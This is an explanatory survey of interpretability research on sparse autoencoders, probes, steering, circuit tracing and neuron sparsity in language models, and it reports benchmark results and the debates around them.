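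Removing unstable latents did little damage to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and the predictions still worsened much less. Together, though, the unstable latents cover nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. Only their individual directions differ between runs. A latent's label in such a region may therefore depend on the random starting point, even though the region itself is a property of the model.

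Too little training can also cause instability. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that with limited training, reconstruction could look finished while the directions from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement between the latents' activations improved more slowly. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern within a single run, where after 5 per cent of training their autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

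### Latents without a good description

Some latents are hard to interpret even when they are stable and important. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma Scope's dense latents, those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. They removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder. It learned almost no dense latents, so the original ones reflected something in the language model itself rather than a failure of training.

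Many dense features have functions that can be described. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others make words that begin with a certain letter more likely. A model needs this kind of information at most positions, so there is no reason for these features to be sparse.

Other latents have no fixed meaning. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such latents and asked a second language model which member of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the most reliable effects, when the examples given to this second model came from the same text, it could not tell in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. These latents affect what the model writes, but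 a single label for all texts would misdescribe them.

The hardest latents to describe lie mostly in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. In one late layer, they made up less than half a per cent of all latents but 40 per cent of the dense ones. Neither the texts that activate them nor the tokens they promote form a recognisable pattern. Yet removing some of them changed how confident the model was in its predictions, apparently through the normalisation that rescales the residual stream. Removing others had little effect, and their function is unknown.

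A latent can also seem unclear only until someone studies it further. One of the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings and saw that it responded to those containing ordinary text. An automated label would probably have been just "base64". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that, among the latents that best identified particular concepts, some had wrong automated labels and some seemed unrelated to the concept they identified.

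### The part that the dictionary leaves out

Even a perfect set of labels would cover only what the autoencoder reconstructs. At an L0 of 160, Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoders missed about 15 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma and nearly 20 per cent in Llama. Variance does not show how much the missing part matters to the model, so researchers also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the loss:

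share recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when zeros replace the activations, and L_rebuilt is the loss when the reconstruction replaces them. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the loss. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5 per cent, but it has many more latents to explain. Both figures depend on zero ablation, which can raise the loss so much that an imperfect reconstruction looks good by comparison.

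Larger dictionaries may never capture everything. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the reconstruction error falls with size roughly as

error = c + b · (number of latents)^(−d)

where *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but *c* remains. A simple linear formula could predict a large part of the error from the original activations, so much of what the autoencoder misses is systematic and not random noise. Choosing the active latents more carefully improved the reconstruction, but it only slightly reduced the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict. Some of what a model represents may therefore not fit a sparse sum of fixed directions at all.

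## Do sparse dictionaries help predict and change what a model does?

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder match concepts that a model uses, people should be able to use a latent to recognise when a concept is present, or change the latent to change the model's output. Researchers have tested both uses against simpler methods, especially a single dense direction in activation space, found from labelled examples without a dictionary.

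### Recognising a concept in difficult data

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to tell whether a text is true. The autoencoder computes its latents from the same activations and loses some information, so with plenty of clean examples an ordinary probe should be more accurate. Latents are more likely to help when examples are few or misleading, because a probe restricted to a handful of meaningful latents can fit fewer accidental patterns.

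*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared it with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard classifiers. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50 per cent.

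Reporting the best test score among many classifiers overstates how well they perform. The researchers therefore chose a classifier for each task using validation data, and measured whether adding the sparse probe to the options improved the results. With ample, balanced data, this procedure picked the sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding the probe also brought no average gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. Wrong labels make validation data unreliable, so for that case the researchers compared the sparse probe directly with logistic regression, and found no improvement.

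The sparse probes also performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, because the latent is not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", would mislead anyone who expected the latent to detect such mentions in other languages. The researchers then had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than it had fallen when the texts changed.

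One result favoured the latents. The output of a latent that responds to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences classed 25 per cent of the labels as wrong. On those sentences, the single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A latent learned without the labels is less likely to pick up their mistakes. But all three methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. Logistic regression had also been able to expose the bad labels.

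The sparse probe's results depended heavily on the baseline. When it could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, it beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of the datasets tested. This fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline probes could also draw on the whole text, through a small attention layer. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results disappeared after the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

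### Does a failed probe mean a failed dictionary?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were worse than dense linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the dense probes were nearly perfect when tested on new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of this result and partly because of parallel work.

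Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary is right. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts would give probes that generalise better only if classifiers relying on few concepts generalise better. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but he thought the large one suggested that the dictionary had missed the concept of harmful intent, or that the model has no single such concept.

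Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent for the model's version would then score worse on human labels while describing the model more accurately. The participant suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead of human labels, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a better test of understanding, and neither probing study ran it. The two studies' results are strong evidence against using latents to classify known concepts, but weaker evidence about what the model represents.

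### Steering a model with one direction

Steering tests causal effects by adding a direction to the model's activations while it generates text and checking whether the corresponding concept appears. Early results were mixed. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from 2024, a single latent for anger worked better than an existing steering vector, but the results for weddings were less clear.

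*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. It took the concepts from the public labels of the autoencoders' own latents. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a model that only repeats the name of the concept gets no credit.

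The simplest competitor, difference in means, needs only an average over texts with the concept and an average over texts without it:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of w to the activations. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Recognising the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
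| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting is the latents' strongest competitor for steering, and difference in means is their strongest competitor for recognition. Much of the latents' poor performance in recognition came from their labels, since choosing a latent with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The gap between recognition and steering was wider for the linear probe, which recognised concepts very well but steered worse than the latents. A direction can therefore carry information about a concept without being a good way to change the model's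 behaviour.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair to the latents. They labelled latents of Gemma 2 9B by matching their activity to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and steered with them on the same benchmark. For several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's but stayed below prompting's. Randomly chosen latents with their public labels did about as badly as before. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so simpler concepts explain part of the gain. But the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone.

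This is good evidence that some latents have the effect their label suggests. It doesn't show how often a user would find a latent for a concept chosen in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from the best matches, and Wu and colleagues started from a random sample of public labels.

### Finding an intermediate result

A model that adds 17 and 25 may compute that it needs to carry a 1. If part of its activations stores this carry, copying in its place the same part from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used swaps of this kind to compare ways of dividing up the activations. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

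The strongest competing method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the hypothesis during training to learn a few dense directions for the variable. For latents and individual entries of the activation vector, the researchers instead trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. The table shows percentages averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Variable | DAS | Plain entries | Latents | Whole vector |
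|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Latents scored below plain entries in all 16 such averages, across three Gemma and Llama question tasks and the addition task. Every method is at chance in the last row, so Gemma may not have a carry variable.

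The benchmark gives DAS an advantage, because only DAS builds its directions for the variable being tested. The plain entries had no such advantage over the latents, so their better scores are stronger evidence. However, the score does not reward readability. A mask over hundreds of unlabelled entries can move the right information without making clear what the model represents. Fixed directions may not be the best units either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

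### Removing a cue without labels for it

All these tests start with labelled examples of a concept. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where such examples are missing. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide perfectly in these data, so the data don't determine which one the classifier should learn. They aimed to make it use profession without any examples of female professors or male nurses.

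They first looked for the latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier's answers. Ablating so many latents one by one takes too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients, roughly as

effect of a latent ≈ (slope of the output with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent)

The resulting circuit had 67 latents. A person read the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender. The researchers set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of examples from all four groups.

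| Classifier | Correct for profession | Agrees with gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 plain entries removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the same ambiguous biographies, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. The best competing method that didn't need balanced data classifies texts by their similarity to a list of named concepts, and it got 83.3 per cent right. The researchers could not run their own method with plain activation entries because they could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which entries to remove, the classifier did much worse than with latents.

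Here the dictionary offered separate, readable candidates that a person could accept or reject, whereas finding a dense gender direction would have required separate labels for gender. But Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and that this lowers his confidence that the method would succeed with subtler cues. Latents for single words also appear in dictionaries of random networks, so removing words such as "she" is an easy test of what a dictionary has learned.

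The same study compared circuits of latents with circuits of plain entries on subject-verb agreement. With latents, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 plain entries explained only half. The count for latents is too favourable, because that circuit also included "error nodes", which carry whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each error node counts as one node but is an entire vector. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

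### Looking for concepts nobody has named

*Position* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, accepts that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts, as in probing and steering, but argues that their strength is discovering unknown ones. An auditor might ask what besides qualifications affects a model's hiring decisions, or a medical researcher might ask which unexpected features of patients' notes predict an illness. A linear probe can't answer these questions because someone has to decide beforehand what it should look for.

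This explains how the negative results and the usefulness of a dictionary could both be real. It also makes the claim harder to test, because there is no list of unknown concepts to score the answers against. In the biographies case, the person had to recognise the unwanted cue rather than discover it. Other methods also compete with dictionaries here. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used a latent for punctuation to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space, but the researchers could find the same flaw by checking where an ordinary probe was most active.

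Marks agrees that sparse autoencoders are more like clustering algorithms than a way of finding the model's true directions. He attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to unanticipated discoveries. He expects more value from cases like the biographies, where people know what to remove but can't collect the data that isolate it.

### Tracing an answer through sparse features

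Attribution graphs use sparse features to form hypotheses about how a model reached one answer. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

imitated output of layer ℓ = Σ (over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^(ℓ′)

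where a^(ℓ′) lists the few active features at layer ℓ′. When features replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The test used prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

Half is too low for explaining particular answers, so the researchers correct the imitation separately for each prompt. They add error nodes for everything the transcoder missed, and freeze the attention weights and the divisors of the normalisation at their values in the real run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output. It also makes the influence of one feature on another linear:

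input to feature t = Σ_s a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier node *s*, and w_(s→t) sums all the direct paths from *s* to *t*. If two features with activations 2 and 1 have weights 0.5 and −0.3, they contribute 1.0 and −0.3 to *t*'s input. The full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but a person must still group and label the hundreds of nodes that remain.

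After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model writes "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these connect to a feature for saying "DAG". Other features respond to the text being inside an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because it holds attention fixed.

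The error nodes guarantee an exact match on one prompt, so that match doesn't prove the mechanism. The evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As with the bracket circuit described earlier, the account had predicted a specific wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues report that interventions mostly had effects in the direction their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

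Such successes are a minority. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that only about 25 per cent of prompts gave a satisfying insight. The original method did not explain how the model chooses where to attend, but Kamath and colleagues later added a way to study this. The error nodes remain unexplained, and features that work by preventing an output are hard to read. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents, reports that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

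These graphs don't require sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders made the graphs clearer and smaller, but say that the same steps also give useful insights with ordinary MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes this approach.

### Comparing an intervention with a random one

Interventions on single latents need a random baseline, just as circuit ablations do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (ICML 2026) includes one for a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. By the usual checks, five groups of latents matched known quantities and reappeared across training runs, and probes could read four quantities from the latents fairly well.

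The researchers then patched single latents and compared the effects on the forecast with those of patching randomly chosen ones. Of the five groups, only the one for how an option's strike price compares with the current price had a larger effect, at 4.49 times the random baseline. The autoencoder had also encoded the quantities represented by the other four groups, but the network apparently did not use them. Without the random baseline, the analysis would have counted all five groups as discoveries. However, a single latent could look unimportant if several others carry the same information, and a forecasting network is very different from a language model.

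A random latent may be a poor comparison if it is rarely active or has little effect. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks that solve physical equations, therefore compared each latent with ten others, matched either by average activation or by the total change they cause in the output. Matching by output change shows whether a latent's effect is specific to a concept or just large. The strength of an intervention also matters when comparing two sparse codes for the same activation. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) scaled interventions until they changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. This narrowed the average differences between some codes, although matching was not possible for every input.

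### Sparsity or a good direction?

The best results on known concepts came from dense directions fitted to the task, so sparsity is not necessary for recognising or changing a concept. Making dictionaries sparser did not improve the results from their latents either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probes worked better with dictionaries that had more latents active. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference in steering between dictionaries with about ten active latents per token and denser ones.

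*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) separates sparsity from the learned directions more directly. It uses latents to match terms with the same meaning across languages, knowledge graphs or biomedical vocabularies, giving more weight to latents that are rarely active. A match scores 1 if the right term is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second, and so on. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and about the same number active. The trained dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one on the biomedical tasks. The random one did worse than the plain dense activations on every task, so neither sparse activity nor the extra weight on rare latents was enough to produce a benefit.

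The trained dictionary's advantage therefore comes from its directions, but a sparsity constraint helped select those directions during training. Measuring the constraint's contribution would require a dictionary of the same width, trained on the same activations without the constraint.

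## Are neurons that seldom fire strongly easier to explain?

Researchers can make that kind of comparison with a network's own neurons by training the same network with and without a limit on how many can be active at once. They can also study ordinary networks, where most neurons are only weakly active on any one token, and test whether the few strong activations are enough to explain what the network does.

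### Making neurons compete

The Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU), which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to give language models sparser neurons. It replaces the usual activation function with

SoLU(x_i) = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

where x_i is the input to neuron *i* and the sum covers all neurons in the layer. With inputs of 4, 2 and 1, three neurons have activations of 3.4, 0.23 and 0.04, so the strongest input suppresses the others. If all three inputs are 4, each activation is only 1.3. A feature therefore keeps its strength when a single neuron carries it and is weakened when several neurons share it.

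SoLU made more neurons look interpretable at first glance, but the models predicted text less well. The designers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after the SoLU, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the spread. They later suspected that this step let the models keep representing overlapping features through small activations. Suppose half of 1,000 neurons have an input of 1 and the rest have an input of 0. SoLU reduces the activations to about 0.0015 and 0, but normalisation turns them into 1 and −1, so a pattern spread over all 1,000 neurons passes through at full strength. Someone who reads only the texts on which each neuron is most active would not notice the pattern.

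### Eight active neurons in each layer

The sparse transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built prevents this, because its top-k rule sets all but 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to exactly zero, and rescaling cannot make them nonzero.

The experiment used 35 models, one for each combination of seven MLP widths and five settings for the maximum number of active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). All had five layers and were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same random seed. The sparse model and its dense controls come from this set.

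| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Automated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

This is among the cleanest tests of activation sparsity because the first two models differ only in the limit. Most other comparisons change something else too. For instance, pruned networks usually get extra training, and a sparse autoencoder replaces the neurons with different units.

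Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each model, and the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from that sampling. Each model has only one seed, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs, but a gap of 0.2 is probably too large to be due to chance.

The score also needs careful interpretation, because the test includes weaker activations than those used to write each description. In the sparse model, the average neuron is active on only about 0.1 per cent of tokens, so its active examples are likely to resemble one another. A dense neuron may be slightly active on many tokens that its description doesn't cover. Counting these activations against the dense neuron is fair, since they also affect the output, but the result doesn't show whether the strong activations of dense neurons are as clear as those of sparse ones.

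Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen sparse neurons by hand, and all 20 responded to a recognisable concept. One responded to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and a third to the moral at the end of a story. These concepts come from short children's stories, the only text the models were trained on. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot find features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world at this scale.

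The neurons also support small circuits. In 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability of the right word, and the median was 12. When the researchers forced a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value in the "Jack was hungry" example, the probability of "eat" fell sharply and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is good causal evidence for one neuron's label, but the controlled comparison with dense models tested only the descriptions, not the circuits.

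### What the sparsity costs

A limit on active neurons makes predictions worse unless the network is also wider. Across the 35 models, the loss closely followed

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layer as a multiple of the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. According to this formula, lowering K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger interpretable models may be affordable. The factor applies between two models that are already sparse, however. Compared with the dense model of equal loss, the sparse one needed eight times as many neurons.

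When Korznikov and colleagues doubled the width to 16,384 neurons and still allowed only 8 to be active, the loss fell further, but 22.9 per cent of the neurons were practically never used, compared with 3.5 per cent in their main model.

### A layer with a known answer

Because the output of each sparse MLP layer is a sum of eight known vectors, the model can also be used to test dictionary methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, with the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest direction in the dictionary was only 0.465. For a transcoder, which had to predict the layer's output from its input, the average was 0.709. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with top-k variants.

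Although the layer's output exactly satisfies the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, most of the directions the autoencoder found were far from the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective, because many dictionaries can rebuild the output but fewer can also reproduce when each part of it appears.

In a second experiment, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Compression can therefore make neurons polysemantic in a network that processes real language, as it does in the toy models of superposition. But the researchers forced this compression by giving the dense layer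 an eighth as many neurons and training it only to imitate the sparse one, so it doesn't follow that ordinary training compresses a hidden sparse network in the same way.

### Sparsity from sending tokens to experts

Many large language models have a form of activation sparsity that their designers introduced to save computation. In these mixture-of-experts models, an MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them. All neurons in the other experts are inactive for that token, but the neurons inside a chosen expert are under no pressure to be sparse.

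Neurons in these models can look very selective. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines why by counting the different tokens that account for a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons were strongly active on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert.

If a router sends an expert only names of colours, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on colours, even if its own weights would respond to many other words. The inneratom-ai researchers tested this by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand.

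The selectivity is still real in the running model, because the neuron never receives the other tokens. But a description such as "detects colours" would attribute to the neuron a selection that the router makes, so an explanation of the model would have to cover the router too. The same researchers have not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model behind the best-known recent claims about clear neurons. They note that its routing depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

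### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries largely because circuits built from a model's own units seemed far too big. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reported that, for subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 dictionary latents explained more of the model's behavior than 1,500 individual entries of its activation vectors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and found that most of the gap came from which entries were used.

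Earlier studies built circuits from the entries of the MLP layer's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry mixes contributions from all of the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output's entries lack.

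The remaining gap came from the method for choosing neurons. Each training example was a pair of prompts such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". As in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the researchers estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the slope of the model's preference for "are" with respect to that activation.

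The slope is difficult to handle because the model is nonlinear, so the slope changes between the two activations. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages it over several points, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for the prompt. A single slope then describes the simplified model.

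With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing those neurons at their average values removed nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and they ran these tests on the original model with a separate set of sentences. Circuits of neurons also have no reconstruction error, whereas the circuits of autoencoder latents could include a node for that error.

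The result weakens one argument for sparse dictionaries, since ordinary neurons can give equally compact circuits without training a second network. It doesn't show that anyone can say what each of the 200 neurons does, because the test measures only their effect on the verb. The test sentences also follow only four simple templates. In a harder task, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represent an intermediate step, such as the state a city is in, and could change the model's answer by intervening on those neurons.

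### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, asked a broader question about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is how much of its neurons' activity it needs on text in general. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, after passing one of them through an activation function:

activation = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and never falls below about −0.28. Since *u* can be positive or negative, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

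On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They conclude that the neurons are functionally sparse without having been trained to be.

They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest, but in the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their small models, a 2.9 per cent increase in loss corresponds to an MLP layer less than half as wide. The exact factor would be different in a large model, but small differences in loss generally correspond to large differences in size.

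The test also left the shared expert, a block of neurons that processes every token, unchanged. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under this rule, counting the shared expert. If the shared expert's neurons are instead selected from the same pool as the others, keeping 12 per cent is enough for the same loss.

### What the weak activations carry

Thousands of weak activations may have a large combined effect even if each one has little effect on its own. In one layer, the test by Tigges and colleagues removed 3,776 activations per token. If each moved the residual stream by 0.05 in an unrelated direction, their combined effect would be only about 3, because most of the movements would cancel out. If they all pointed the same way, it would be 189. The modest rise in loss suggests that the truth is much closer to the first case.

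The average loss can still hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which implies that removing the weakest activations had damaged it. The term presumably refers to cases in which *g* and *u* are both negative. With *g* = −1 and *u* = −2, for example, the activation is 0.54, whereas *g* = 3 and *u* = 2 give 5.7. The form of SiLU tends to make double-negative activations small, so a rule that ranks neurons by activation size discards them even if later layers depend on them.

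Weak activations also make a neuron's meaning less definite. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. A description based on its strongest activations would be incomplete but still identify the right subject. SoLU may have had a worse problem, in which small activations could carry information unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning. Nobody has measured how often either problem occurs across a large model.

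### Testing written descriptions

For the strong activations, Tigges and colleagues looked at the texts on which a neuron is active and also traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important causally than the others, but some were polysemantic by this standard too.

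AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one test, a language model used a description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. The test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. Given the description "American states", the model would usually pick out the right passage even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

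A second test replaced a neuron's strong activations with the values that a language model predicted from the description. The predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the maximum damage that this procedure could repair after the neuron was removed. This test is stricter because an overly broad description would produce activations in the wrong places and change the model's predictions.

Agents also used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates the neurons, because the texts did not exist when the descriptions were written. However, a text that strongly activates a neuron provides little evidence about what else might activate it.

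Together, these tests show that the stronger an activation is, the better people or agents can describe it. They compare strong and weak activations of the same neuron, so they don't establish that rarely active neurons are clearer than often active ones, or that training a model to be sparser would make its neurons clearer. Only experiments that impose sparsity, such as the one by Korznikov and colleagues, address the effect of training for sparsity.

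### Do most neurons have one job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes a stronger claim about ordinary neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-authored the study by Tigges and colleagues, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

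The figure is far from those of 2023, when Bricken and colleagues' median rating for neurons was 0 and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard has also changed. Bricken and colleagues deliberately rated weak and moderate activations, while Cammarata gives more weight to strong ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on this threshold and on what counts as one thing.

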